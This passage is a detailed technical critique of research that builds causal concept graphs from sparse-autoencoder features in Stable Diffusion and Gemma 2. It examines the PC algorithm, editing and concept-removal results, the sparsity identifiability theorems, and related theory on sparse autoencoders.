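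Next, PC tests each pair again while holding the remaining feature fixed. Eyes and mouth coincide in 320 of the pictures with an active face and in 20 of the others, exactly as often as independent features would in each group. PC therefore deletes the link between eyes and mouth and records that they are independent given the face. It keeps the link between face and eyes. In the 500 pictures with an active mouth, for example, the two coincide 320 times, rather than the 272 expected if they were independent. By symmetry, PC also keeps the link between face and mouth. The result is the chain eyes – face – mouth. With more features, PC would continue by holding two fixed, then three, and so on.

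In the last stage, PC assigns directions to the links where it can. It can rule out a graph in which both arrows point into the face, because holding the face fixed made the eyes and mouth independent. Three graphs remain: influence could run from the face to both the eyes and the mouth, from the eyes through the face to the mouth, or from the mouth through the face to the eyes. All three produce the same independences, so PC leaves the links without arrows.

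PC can draw arrows from a different table. Suppose the eyes and the mouth are each active in half of the 1,000 pictures, independently of each other, and the face is active in exactly the 250 pictures where both are. PC deletes the link between eyes and mouth in the first round. But among the 750 pictures without a face, 250 have active eyes, 250 have an active mouth, and none have both, so the two features are dependent when the face is held fixed. If the table contains every relevant variable, only arrows from the eyes and the mouth into the face can explain this, so PC draws eyes → face ← mouth.

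### What a link can mean

Kong and colleagues think of concepts the way this second table suggests. In their theory, a whole is an effect of its parts, and they describe ear and mouth features as contributing causally to a cat's face. Inside the generator, influence has to run the other way, because the activations at timestep 899 come before those at timestep 100. An arrow from an eye feature at timestep 100 to a face feature at timestep 899 could therefore describe how faces are composed, but not a step in the computation.

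In an appendix, the researchers explain that "innate" refers to the causal structure of the natural process behind the data, in which eyes and a nose are components of a face. This structure belongs to faces, and a generator trained on pictures of them may well reflect it, but a link in the graph doesn't show that the generator uses one concept to produce the other.

PC also assumes that the table contains every common cause of its columns. If we delete the face column from the first table, eyes and mouth still coincide 340 times instead of the 250 expected by chance, and there is no other column to hold fixed. PC then links them directly, although neither influences the other. In a diffusion run, the prompt and the starting noise affect the features at all three timesteps, but neither is in the table. The word "cat" could activate a face feature at timestep 899 and separately activate an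 eye feature at timestep 100. PC might link the two even if the first had no effect on the second. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes and marks the links that they could explain.

Missing links are also hard to interpret because the features are rare. Two independent features that each make the list in 1 per cent of 10,000 pictures should coincide about once. A few dozen coincidences would clearly indicate dependence, but holding other features fixed splits those pictures into ever smaller groups. PC deletes a link whenever it fails to detect a dependence, whether because the features are independent or because the group was too small to tell.

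### The cat, the panda and the ice cubes

The main example is a graph for a picture of a cat. At timestep 899, one feature covers the cat's whole face. At timestep 500, one feature covers the center of the face and another covers the upper part. At timestep 100, one feature is active on the eyes and another on the mouth.

Steering the whole-face feature changes the structure and fur pattern of the cat's face. Steering the upper-face feature changes only that region, and steering an eye feature changes the shape and color of the eyes but not the rest of the face. In these examples, steering each feature has the effect its heatmap suggests, which is good evidence about what the nodes represent.

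If the link means that the face feature influences the eye feature, steering the face feature at timestep 899 should change the eye feature's activation at timestep 100 more than it changes the activations of features not linked to the face. This would be easy to test by applying the SAE for timestep 100 to the activations from the steered run. Kong and colleagues report only the effect of steering on the finished picture.

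Another graph, for a panda, has one feature for the whole animal at timestep 899, two for different components at timestep 500, and three for details at timestep 100. One of the two features at timestep 500, number 1026, also covers the upper part of the cat's face. Perhaps it represents the top of an animal's head, a part that many animals share. It could also respond to the upper middle of the picture, where the head usually is. A picture with the head near the bottom edge would help decide between these explanations.

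Other examples fit the part-whole reading less well. One feature at timestep 899 covers a cup, and one at timestep 500 covers the ice cubes in it. Another pair covers a dog wearing a crown and the crown. Ice cubes are not part of a cup, and a crown is not part of a dog, but in each pair one region lies inside the other, which is useful to know for editing. The researchers steer the cup feature to get a new cup and subtract the ice-cube feature to remove the ice, leaving the background unchanged.

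To name features, the researchers choose a concept, generate pictures from prompts about it, and note which features are consistently among the strongest. They then follow the links in the graph to related features and use heatmaps to confirm what each feature means. This is a sensible way to find features for an edit, but it means the illustrated graphs are small pieces selected around familiar subjects. The paper doesn't report how many links in the full graph connect a whole with one of its parts.

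### Measuring the levels

Kong and colleagues ran two larger experiments to compare the timesteps. In the first, they took the strongest features in 1,000 pictures and measured how much of the picture each feature covered, counting the places where its heatmap exceeded 0.1. In the second, they generated pictures from 10,000 prompts in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, then generated each picture again with the strongest feature at one timestep switched off. They compared the two versions using LPIPS and CLIP similarity. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure visual difference, and 0 means identical. CLIP similarity compares what the two pictures depict, and 1 means identical.

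| Timestep | Area covered, strongest feature | Area covered, average of top ten | LPIPS after switching off | CLIP similarity after switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.220 | 0.948 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

These numbers support a coarse-to-fine order. The strongest feature covers about half the picture at timestep 899 and about a quarter at timestep 100, and switching it off has an effect 110 times larger, measured by LPIPS, at the noisier timestep 899. This difference is less surprising than its size suggests, because an early change has many more steps in which to spread, whatever the feature represents.

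Measured by area, though, the three levels look more like two, since the strongest feature covers 30 per cent of the picture at timestep 500 and 27 per cent at timestep 100. The cat graph puts the center of the face at one of these timesteps and the eyes and mouth at the other, but typical features at the two timesteps differ much less in size than this example suggests.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that features at timestep 100 control the details. The strongest feature there covers 27 per cent of the picture on average, yet removing it changes almost nothing. The picture may be nearly finished by then, and steering may produce visible new eyes only because it pushes the feature well beyond its normal strength. Alternatively, neighboring timesteps may carry the same information and make up for the loss at a single one. In either case, the eye feature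 may have much less influence in an ordinary run than the steered pictures suggest.

Both experiments average over features at the same timestep, so they would give the same results even if every face feature were linked to the wrong eyes or the graph had no links.

### Changing the sparsity level

Kong and colleagues' theorem makes sparsity a condition for recovering the true concepts, so they also tested the effect of changing $K$. They trained two more SAEs at timestep 500, with $K = 4$ and $K = 100$, and kept $K = 10$ at the other timesteps. Then they repeated the causal discovery with each version of the middle level.

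They describe the graph with $K = 100$ as too dense to interpret, with many redundant and irrelevant links. The graph with $K = 4$ was cleaner but lacked nodes needed to explain the picture. To measure this, they generated 100 pictures of pandas from different random seeds and compared the heatmaps at timestep 500. Overlap is the area two heatmaps share, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If two heatmaps cover 100 points each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Coverage is the share of the picture that all the heatmaps cover together.

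| Sparsity level | Overlap (lower is better) | Coverage, per cent (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $K = 4$ | 0.108 ± 0.128 | 26.37 ± 17.24 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.089 ± 0.079 | 47.90 ± 12.50 |
| $K = 100$ | 0.235 ± 0.132 | 37.46 ± 17.31 |

The standard deviations are large, and for $K = 4$ the deviation in overlap is larger than the average. If these are deviations across the 100 pictures, the standard error of each average is about a tenth of its standard deviation, and the difference in overlap between two rows has a standard error of roughly 0.015. The gap of 0.019 between $K = 4$ and $K = 10$ could then easily be chance, but the gap of 0.146 between $K = 10$ and $K = 100$ is too large for that. The differences in coverage, of 10 and 22 percentage points, are also well beyond their standard error of about 2 points.

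For pandas at this timestep, an SAE with $K = 10$ gives features that overlap less than those from $K = 100$ and cover more of the animal and its surroundings than those from either $K = 4$ or $K = 100$. The sparsity level therefore affects how neatly features divide a picture. Sparser codes aren't always better, though, since $K = 4$ has by far the lowest coverage and no clear advantage in overlap.

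Coverage falls from $K = 10$ to $K = 100$, which is odd because a hundred features should usually cover more of the picture than ten if the heatmaps include every active feature. Perhaps the measurement used only some of the features, or the SAE with $K = 100$ spreads the same activation over many weak features that do not show up on the heatmaps. The result may then depend on the cutoff as well as the SAE.

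The denser graph at $K = 100$ may partly result from how the table works. If the table keeps the $K$ strongest features at each timestep, a picture contributes 100 ones at the middle level instead of 10. Each picture then has 1,000 pairs of active features between the middle level and either neighbor, compared with 100 pairs at $K = 10$ and 40 at $K = 4$. With more features to connect, the graph would likely be larger even if the individual features were just as meaningful.

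These experiments do not compare a sparse code with a dense representation. The researchers describe $K = 100$ as the condition without enforced sparsity, but only 2 per cent of the 5,120 features are active even then. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found readable features with less sparse codes. A direct comparison would build the same kind of table from the ten largest entries in the original activation, or from ten random directions, and run PC on it. If the resulting graphs were equally clear, their clarity would be due to the table's top-ten rule rather than the SAE.

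Overlap is also an incomplete measure of a hierarchy, because the test measures it only among features at timestep 500. A low value is as consistent with a flat list of parts as with a hierarchy. A fuller test would also measure how much of each child's heatmap lies inside its parent's, compared with unlinked pairs.

### Edits with and without the levels

The practical case for the hierarchy rests on image editing. Kong and colleagues compared three ways of making an edit: changing the text prompt, steering SAE features without regard to levels, and steering each feature only at its own timestep. The edits were adding a tabby pattern to a cat's face, adding mountains to a landscape, and replacing a rock with a textured tree stump. CLIP-I measures how similar the edited picture is to the original:

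| Edit | Text prompt | SAE without hierarchy | SAE with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby pattern | 0.91 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.93 ± 0.04 |
| Mountains | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Tree stump | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

An arrow in the paper's table marks lower CLIP-I as better, which would make the hierarchical method the worst of the three. But the text describes the method's high CLIP-I and fidelity to the original pictures as strengths. The text must be right, because the aim was to change one thing and keep everything else.

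An edit that changed nothing would score 1 for similarity, so the researchers also measured how well each result matched the description of the edit. The hierarchical method scored 0.28 for the tabby pattern, 0.33 for the mountains and 0.31 for the stump, equal to or slightly above the other two methods. It made about the same edits while changing the rest of each picture less, most clearly for the mountains.

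This result is useful for deciding when to steer. Adding a direction at many timesteps disturbs more of the picture than adding it at one, and a feature for fine texture shouldn't change the layout. But an editor only needs to know the right timestep, and a search over timesteps could find it without a graph. The links would help if they shortened the search. Kong and colleagues suggest that after finding the feature for a tree stump, someone who wants to change its texture could look only at the low-level features linked to it. They don't measure how much time this saves or how often the right feature is among those links.

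For concept removal, they subtract a nudity feature and claim the best result on every benchmark. In their table, though, an earlier method, MACE, lets fewer nude pictures through on two of them, with 0.70 per cent against 1.05 on Ring-A-Bell and 1.51 against 2.11 on UnlearnDiffAtk. The 1.51 looks like a copying error, since *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) gives 2.82 for MACE on UnlearnDiffAtk. But both papers list another method, TraSCE, at 0.70 on that benchmark, so the claim fails there either way.

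The researchers also applied their method to Flux.1-Schnell, a newer image generator with 12 billion parameters and a different architecture. They trained SAEs with 12,288 features and $K = 20$ at all four of the only denoising steps it needs. Subtracting one feature reduced the average share of nude pictures on Ring-A-Bell from 51.58 to 7.01 per cent and slightly lowered picture quality on ordinary prompts.

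The Flux result shows that the SAE approach is not limited to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it is less useful as evidence for the hierarchy because the researchers subtracted feature 4390 at three of the four timesteps. Feature numbers differ between SAEs, so they presumably took the direction from one SAE and used it at all three. That counts against the advice to steer a feature only at its own level, and suggests that at least this concept has a similar direction throughout most of the run.

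### Three bands of text in Gemma 2

The first version of the paper, from 11 December 2025, made the same claim about language models. Its abstract mentioned concept graphs from leading generative models, including models that write text, but the revised abstract mentions only text-to-image models. The evidence for text is an experiment in Appendix B of the first version on Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

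A language model has no denoising steps, so Kong and colleagues based the levels of the hierarchy on the position of words in the text. At each token, the model can draw on everything before it, so it has more context to summarize at later tokens. In their example, a man secretly buys balloons, sends coded messages to friends and looks up cake recipes. These are separate facts until the sentence mentions a surprise party for his sister, after which a single concept can cover all of them.

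They took 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large text dataset for training language models, and divided the tokens of each into three consecutive bands. They used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and ran the first band through one at layer 18, the second through one at layer 19 and the third through one at layer 20. The first band supplied the low-level features and the last band the high-level ones. PC then linked features across the bands, as it had across timesteps.

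The results are two illustrated graphs, with no quantitative measurements. In one graph, a feature from the middle band that is active on pronouns and other references to people is linked to two features from the last band, one for a humorous tone and one for the role of a dog. The other graph has a high-level feature for what the researchers call "yell mode", where words in capitals convey a strong tone. Below it is a feature for emphasis, and below that are three features for different aspects of importance.

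Emphasis is plausibly a component of shouting. But a pronoun is neither a kind of humor nor a part of it, and a joke about a dog doesn't have to refer to people. The simplest explanation for the link is that humorous stories about dogs contain many pronouns. The researchers call the pronoun feature a causal factor for the other two, but as the first table showed, PC can't determine from three features alone whether the middle one of a chain influences the other two. The directions of the arrows would have to come from other features in the graph or from the order of the text.

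The levels are doubtful because the end of a text doesn't always sum up what came before. A surprise party at the end of a sentence does, but a news report puts its summary in the first paragraph and minor details at the end. A feature for the report's general subject could therefore be active in the first band, and the method would count it as low-level. Because each band has its own layer, a difference between two levels could also come from either the position in the text or the layer. Running all three bands through the same SAE would separate these effects, and reversing the bands would show whether equally convincing graphs appear when the end of a text counts as the lowest level.

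The order for text is also the reverse of the order for images, since the last features count as high-level in Gemma and the first ones do in Stable Diffusion. Both choices have a rationale, because a picture starts with its layout and a reader understands a story only gradually. But in both cases the researchers decided which features would be at the top before running PC. The text experiment can't show that sparsity revealed anything, because the SAEs were ready-made and the appendix doesn't compare different levels of sparsity.

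A graph of this kind needs at least a comparison with chance. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) scores causal graphs of SAE features from the older language model GPT-2 Medium against a random baseline. Its SAE represents activations of 1,024 numbers with only 256 features, 13 of which are active for each text. The training loss also penalizes features that vary together. This may make the causal links easier to separate, but it makes a hierarchy harder to find, because a parent that is active whenever its child is active must vary with it.

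## A theorem linking sparsity to the recovery of concepts

A chance baseline can show whether the links in a concept graph are better than random, but not whether its nodes are the right concepts. For that, Kong and colleagues prove a theorem that, under certain conditions, any model that reproduces the distribution of pictures with few enough links between concepts must contain the true concepts. By true concepts they mean factors in the real-world process that produced the data, such as a person's age or an object's pose. They start from causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the observations.

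### Wholes as effects of their parts

In most hierarchical models, the general concept causes the specific ones. A dog's breed, for example, determines the look of its eyes and nose. A selection model reverses the arrows and treats a high-level concept as an effect of its constituents, the lower-level variables that compose it:

$$Z_l = g_l(Z_{l+1}).$$

The numbering starts at the top, with the text prompt as $Z_0$, and the picture $X$ comes at the bottom.

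Kong and colleagues use the example of a bicycle. Wheels, a frame and handlebars can go together in countless ways, but pictures of bicycles show only the arrangements that make a bicycle, and this filtering is the selection. Suppose the frame and the gap between the wheels each come in three sizes, and a bicycle needs the two to match. Then only three of the nine combinations make a bicycle. Among all nine, the size of the frame gives no information about the gap, but among the three bicycles it determines the gap.

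Given a bicycle, the usual model picks each part independently, so here the frame and wheels would mismatch in six cases out of nine. An extra link between frame and wheels would prevent this, but an object with many parts would need many such links. A selection model needs only one link per part, and Kong and colleagues argue that minimality therefore favors it.

The usual model can also avoid this problem by adding a concept for the size of the bicycle, which can set both the frame and the gap without a link between them. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, suggests extra levels of this kind and keeps the usual direction, from general to specific. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't determine which way the arrows point. Neither does Stable Diffusion, since both papers model images as generated from the top level down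 and treat noisier timesteps as higher levels.

### Recovering each concept separately

The theorem guarantees component-wise identifiability. If $Z$ are the true concepts and $\hat Z$ the learned ones, there must be a reordering $\pi$ and invertible functions $h_i$ such that

$$\hat Z_i = h_i\big(Z_{\pi(i)}\big) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A learned model can recover the concepts even if it lists them in a different order and measures them on different scales. If the true concepts are wheel size $w$ and door height $d$, a model that learns the pair $(2d,\ w+1)$ has recovered them. The pair $(w+d,\ w-d)$ contains the same information but doesn't count as recovery, because changing either number alone changes both the wheel and the door. A theorem that allows such mixtures identifies only the group, or subspace, to which the concepts belong.

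### The four conditions

Informativeness means that the picture fully determines the concepts at every level. Formally, for each level $l$, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, $g_l : (Z_l, \epsilon_l) \mapsto X$, produces the picture $X$ from the concepts $Z_l$ and independent noise $\epsilon_l$. The condition fails if, for example, a tree hides a bicycle's handlebars, because the picture then doesn't determine their shape.

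Smooth density is a technical requirement. The density $p(z_{l+1} \mid z_l)$ must have no jumps or spikes, so that the proof can take derivatives.

Sufficient variability means that the constituents of a whole respond to changes in it in sufficiently different ways. Let $Z$ be a whole with $n$ constituents, whose values are $\tilde z = (\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_n)$, and define

$$\mathbf{w}(\tilde z, z) = \left(\frac{\partial \log p(\tilde z \mid z)}{\partial \tilde z_1},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial \log p(\tilde z \mid z)}{\partial \tilde z_n}\right).$$

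For every $\tilde z$, there must be $n+1$ values of the whole, $z^{(0)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$, such that the $n$ differences $\mathbf{w}(\tilde z, z^{(i)}) - \mathbf{w}(\tilde z, z^{(0)})$ are linearly independent.

Suppose wheel size and door height are each normally distributed, with variance 1 and an average that depends on the kind of car. Each entry of $\mathbf{w}$ is the average minus the actual value, so the differences in $\mathbf{w}$ between kinds of car equal the differences between their averages. If the averages are $(0, 0)$ for a small car, $(1, 2)$ for a medium one and $(2, 3)$ for a large one, the differences from the small car are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the condition holds. If the large car had $(2, 4)$ instead, the average wheel size and door height would always change in the same proportion, and the condition would fail.

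Read literally, this condition conflicts with the equation for selection. If the constituents determine the whole, a given wheel and door are compatible with only one kind of car, but the condition requires three. The theorem formally assumes only the downward process, in which the whole sets the probabilities of its constituents, so it still applies if the constituents only make a certain whole likely.

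Sparse connectivity is where minimality comes in. Write $C(Z)$ for the set of constituents of $Z$. For each constituent $\tilde Z$ there must be a set $\mathcal{W}$ of wholes that have $\tilde Z$, and nothing else, in common:

$$\bigcap_{Z \in \mathcal{W}} C(Z) = \{\tilde Z\}.$$

The learned model has to satisfy only the first two conditions, but it must also reproduce the distribution of pictures and give each whole no more constituents than it really has, $|C(\hat Z)| \le |C(Z)|$. Nobody knows the true number, but the proof shows that no model can match the data with fewer. The model that matches the data with the fewest links therefore meets this last requirement.

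### From groups to single concepts

The proof starts at the top, where the captions supply the values of the text concepts. Let $c$ be the concepts that change with the word "car" and $v$ the ones that don't, and let $\hat c$ and $\hat v$ be their learned counterparts. The true and the learned model produce the same pictures for every text. Comparing two values $u$ and $u_0$ of the text and differentiating with respect to $\hat v_j$ gives

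$$\sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\Big(\log p(c \mid u) - \log p(c \mid u_0)\Big)\,\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \hat v_j} = 0.$$

The first factors are the differences from the variability condition, which are $(1, 2)$ for the wheel and $(2, 3)$ for the door. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the true wheel and door change with a learned concept that "car" does not affect. Then $a + 2b = 0$ and $2a + 3b = 0$, so $a = b = 0$ and nothing leaks between the groups. If the differences were parallel, such as $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, both equations would reduce to $a + 2b = 0$, which would allow a leak with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$.

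The learned group for "car" must therefore have at least as many members as the true one, and the limit on constituents stops it from having more. The learned group contains the same information as the true concepts "wheel" and "door", but its members may still mix the two.

The proof separates them by comparing groups. Suppose two concepts change with "car", two with "bicycle", and three with at least one of these words. Then $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ concept changes with both. An earlier result shows that the information shared by two identified groups is also identifiable, so if the overlap contains a single concept, the learned model must have isolated it. Once all the first-level concepts are identified, the proof uses them in place of the text to identify the second level, and so on down to the picture.

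### Cars, bicycles and houses

Suppose a car has two constituents, a wheel and a door, and a bicycle has a wheel and a handlebar. The two objects share only the wheel, so the condition holds for the wheel. It fails for the door, because the only object with a door also has a wheel. If we add a house with a door and a roof, the condition holds for the door too, since the car and the house share nothing else. But it still fails for the handlebar and the roof, which each belong to only one object. Adding a fourth object with just these two constituents, such as a snowmobile with a canopy, would make the condition hold for all four.

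| Wholes in the data | Wheel | Door | Handlebar | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bicycle | singled out | no | no | absent |
| Car, bicycle, house | singled out | singled out | no | no |
| Car, bicycle, house, snowmobile | singled out | singled out | singled out | singled out |

The condition fails for a constituent if some other constituent belongs to all the same wholes. Because the condition is only sufficient, a learner might still find the door without the house, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

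This is how Kong and colleagues explain why a learner fuses a knight and a horse that always appear together. If both belong only to a joust, every overlap that includes one includes the other. A pasture with a horse and grass would single out the horse, and a banquet with a knight and a table would do the same for the knight. However, their remark is about which things appear together in pictures, while the condition is about links. Knights and horses could often appear separately and still fail the condition if every whole that has one as a constituent also has the other.

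Single concepts can also be separated from their groups without assuming sparsity. *Learning by Analogy* proves component-wise identifiability for a continuous hierarchy without limiting the number of links. It assumes instead that the parts are independent once the level above is known. It also requires more variability, with $2n + 1$ values of the level above (five instead of three for two parts) and conditions on second derivatives.

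### The fewest states for text

The first version of Kong and colleagues' paper has a separate theorem for text. Words are discrete, so the concepts in this theorem have a finite number of states, and minimality means the fewest states instead of the fewest links.

Suppose the probabilities for the rest of the text are the same after "big dog" as after "large dog", and likewise for "big cat" and "large cat". A concept that summarizes the phrase then needs only two states, although its constituents have four combinations. A learned concept with a third state, to distinguish "big dog" from "large dog", would violate minimality. The proof constructs concepts by grouping combinations that have the same implications for the rest of the text.

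The theorem also requires that each concept have fewer states than its constituents have combinations, and that real text use only some of the states that random combinations would produce. No two hidden concepts may have the same neighbors in the graph, and splitting a concept in two must break the model's independences or this rule about neighbors. If all the conditions hold, a learned model that matches the distribution of texts and has no superfluous states recovers every concept at every level.

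An SAE matches this theorem more closely than the one for pictures, because a smaller $K$ reduces the number of states. With 16 features, there are 120 ways to have two active but only 16 ways to have one. However, the theorem merges two states only if the difference between them doesn't affect the rest of the text, while an SAE can merge them if this adds little reconstruction error. An SAE could therefore lose a small change in the activation that greatly affects the next sentence.

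### An earlier theorem with the arrows reversed

The discrete approach goes back to *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, which models general concepts as causes of specific ones and proves a theorem that does not require captions. Each combination of discrete concepts, such as a kind of ear and a kind of eye, allows a continuous range of pictures that vary in lighting, size and angle. If every picture determines its concepts, these ranges do not overlap, so a learner can identify the combination from the picture alone.

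To find the higher levels, the proof examines tables of probabilities. Suppose a dog's eyes and fur depend on each other only through its breed, and there are two equally common breeds. In the first, the eyes are of type 1 or 2 and the fur is of type 1 or 2, all equally likely and independent. In the second, both are always of type 3. The joint probabilities, with eyes in the rows and fur in the columns, are

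$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac18 & \tfrac18 & 0 \\ \tfrac18 & \tfrac18 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This table is the sum of two simpler tables in which eyes and fur are independent, and it can't be written as a single table of that kind. The non-negative rank of $P$ is the smallest number of such tables that sum to $P$. Here it is two, the number of breeds, even though breed is not a variable in the table. Given many such ranks, a search algorithm can reconstruct the hidden hierarchy, except for some redundant variables and some arrows that can't be determined from the data.

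The theorem also places conditions on the graph, including that, at the lowest level, the set of picture elements one concept influences must not lie inside the set another influences. A door that appears only in wholes with wheels fails the later sparsity condition for the same reason, because the set of wholes with doors lies inside the set of wholes with wheels.

In tests on artificial data from nine known graphs, the method scored between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery, while an earlier method scored between 0.63 and 0.69. This confirms that the method works on data built to meet its conditions. The researchers wrote that their theory "does not directly translate to guarantees" for diffusion models, for which they made only an intuitive argument. In an image of a beach, heavy noise hides the texture of the sand but leaves the beach visible, so a network that works at high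 noise should represent high-level concepts.

### Few links and few active features

The later paper goes further and describes training an SAE with a fixed $K$ as an approximation of the sparsity the theorem requires. But the theorem limits the number of links between concepts, while TopK limits the number of features active at once, and either number can be small when the other is large.

Suppose every whole has two constituents and shares neither with any other whole. The graph is then very sparse, but an activation that encodes ten wholes has 20 active constituents, and an SAE with $K = 10$ would drop at least half of them. Now suppose a single concept, animal, is linked to 200 kinds of eye, ear, beak and fin, but no activation encodes more than six of them. The graph is dense, but an SAE with $K = 10$ could represent every activation.

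The PC algorithm removes links only after the SAEs have fixed the features, whereas in the theorem the limit on links helps determine what the concepts are. If an SAE has learned one feature for a mixture of eyes and mouth, removing links from that feature won't separate the two. The test with different values of $K$ on Stable Diffusion therefore varied a quantity that does not appear in the theorem.

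The theorem also compares two complete models that generate the same distribution of pictures, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations of a frozen network. That network was trained without any limit on the links between concepts. The proof also depends on finding groups of concepts that change with the text and then finding where those groups overlap, but each SAE is trained on the activations at one timestep, without the prompts or the level above.

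The features also have the wrong form for the theorem, which requires learned concepts to have smooth densities and be invertible functions of the true concepts. A TopK feature is exactly zero on most inputs, so its density has a spike at zero. If the true concept is continuous, such as the size of an eye, the feature is zero over a range of values and can't be inverted there.

A researcher could apply the theorem more directly by limiting the links while training the generator. *Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a generator that learns text and image concepts with sparse connections between them, and reports better control over pictures than existing methods. *Learning by Analogy* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a penalty on overlap between the image regions for different concepts, and calls this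 a practical surrogate for a sparse graph. Without the penalty, the score for global properties of the picture fell from 85.77 to 83.09, but the score for relations between objects rose from 86.82 to 87.14. That rise is small compared with the variation between runs, so the penalty made no clear difference to relations, though one might expect relations to benefit most if sparse links were what mattered.

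### The authors' replies

Kong and colleagues accept that nobody can check assumptions about hidden concepts directly, and that theirs may not hold everywhere. But they argue that the conditions may not need to hold exactly. They are encouraged by research on approximate identifiability, which has found that a learner can still recover good representations when some assumptions are slightly wrong.

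This would help if the true graph were nearly sparse enough, or if the SAE limited nearly the right quantity. But the SAE limits active features, which doesn't approximate a limit on links. Kong and colleagues also note that much of this research concerns models with a single level. When a proof uses each level to find the next, errors at the top could grow at lower levels, and their theorem doesn't bound them.

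Their other reply is that the method works. Enforcing sparsity with SAEs produced meaningful graphs, and steering the features changed the pictures as expected. They consider these results perhaps more convincing than any argument for the assumptions. But mixtures of true concepts can also be useful for steering. A feature that combined the shape of a cat's face with the pattern of its fur would be a failure by the theorem's standard, yet it would cover the face and change it when steered, just as their whole-face feature does.

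Artificial data would allow a much better test. Researchers could generate pictures from a known graph, train a diffusion model and SAEs on them, and check whether each feature matches one true concept. They could also separately vary the number of links and the number of concepts per picture to find out which kind of sparsity matters.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders themselves

Other researchers have proved results about the kind of sparsity that SAEs do enforce. These results concern the features that make up an activation, and these features need not correspond to causes in the outside world.

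*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that when features are so rare that almost every input has only one, an SAE with enough units has a unique solution, which recovers the true features. When features are less rare, some come out too weak or vanish. The one-feature condition also rules out hierarchies, because a picture of a poodle would have to activate the features for poodle and dog together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a fixed maximum, and proves that the smallest set of features that explains the data is identifiable even when its size is unknown.

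In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask only that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same features and codes. If they don't, at least one run must have missed the true features. They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not be enough to make the codes agree. Take the directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (1, 1)$, ignoring the convention that directions have length 1. The activation $(2, 1)$ equals both $2a + b$ and $a + c$. Both codes have two active features and reconstruct the activation exactly, so two SAEs with the same dictionary could assign it different features.

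The ambiguity arises because $a + b - c = 0$. Nelson and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that any combination of the features in two observed codes has nearly the same squared length as its list of strengths:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small. For $z = (1, 1, -1)$ the left side is $3(1 - \delta)$ but the middle is zero, so this dictionary fails.

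They also assume that for every feature, two randomly chosen inputs sometimes have that feature and no other in common. This assumption closely resembles Kong and colleagues' sparse connectivity, but applies to activations instead of links. The assumption fails in a strict is-a hierarchy, because any two pictures with an active poodle feature also share an active dog feature. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover an SAE that has learned a perfect is-a hierarchy.

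Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, do cover this case. They assume that every activation is a combination of at most $K$ features from a fixed, well-behaved dictionary. If the data include a rich enough variety of all combinations of $K$ features, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features. They illustrate this with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This person can now describe the usual view with one word instead of two, but needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree alone.

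Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $K$, a small SAE still approximately recovers the features most prevalent in its training data, and that a larger one recovers these and more. This result assumes that each feature in a pair sometimes appears without the other. A further theorem extends it, with an adjustment, to hierarchies in which the parent feature is active whenever the child is. A large enough SAE should then contain both parent and child.

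They tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, while the directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, matched in at most 15 per cent of cases. This much agreement would be surprising if SAE features were arbitrary. However, transformers with random weights also give readable features, so some of the agreement may come from regularities in the text.

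## Image concepts across the denoising steps

Kong and colleagues treat timesteps 899, 500 and 100 as levels of abstraction, so their hierarchy depends on how concepts change while a picture forms. Tinaz and colleagues studied this change in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using SAEs for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run. Features at the first step already roughly predicted where objects would appear in the final image.

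### Reading the layout at the first step

The SAEs sit at three blocks that take in the prompt. One block is at the narrowest point of the network, where the grid of image locations is 8 × 8. The other two are on either side of it, with 16 × 16 grids. Each SAE has 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 can be active at a location.

To label the features, the researchers generated pictures from 40,000 captions and ran programs that find and outline the objects in each finished picture. A feature got the label "dog" if the overlap between the region where it was active and the outline of a dog was above 0.5. Many features got several labels. The researchers summarized each feature's labels by averaging their word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together.

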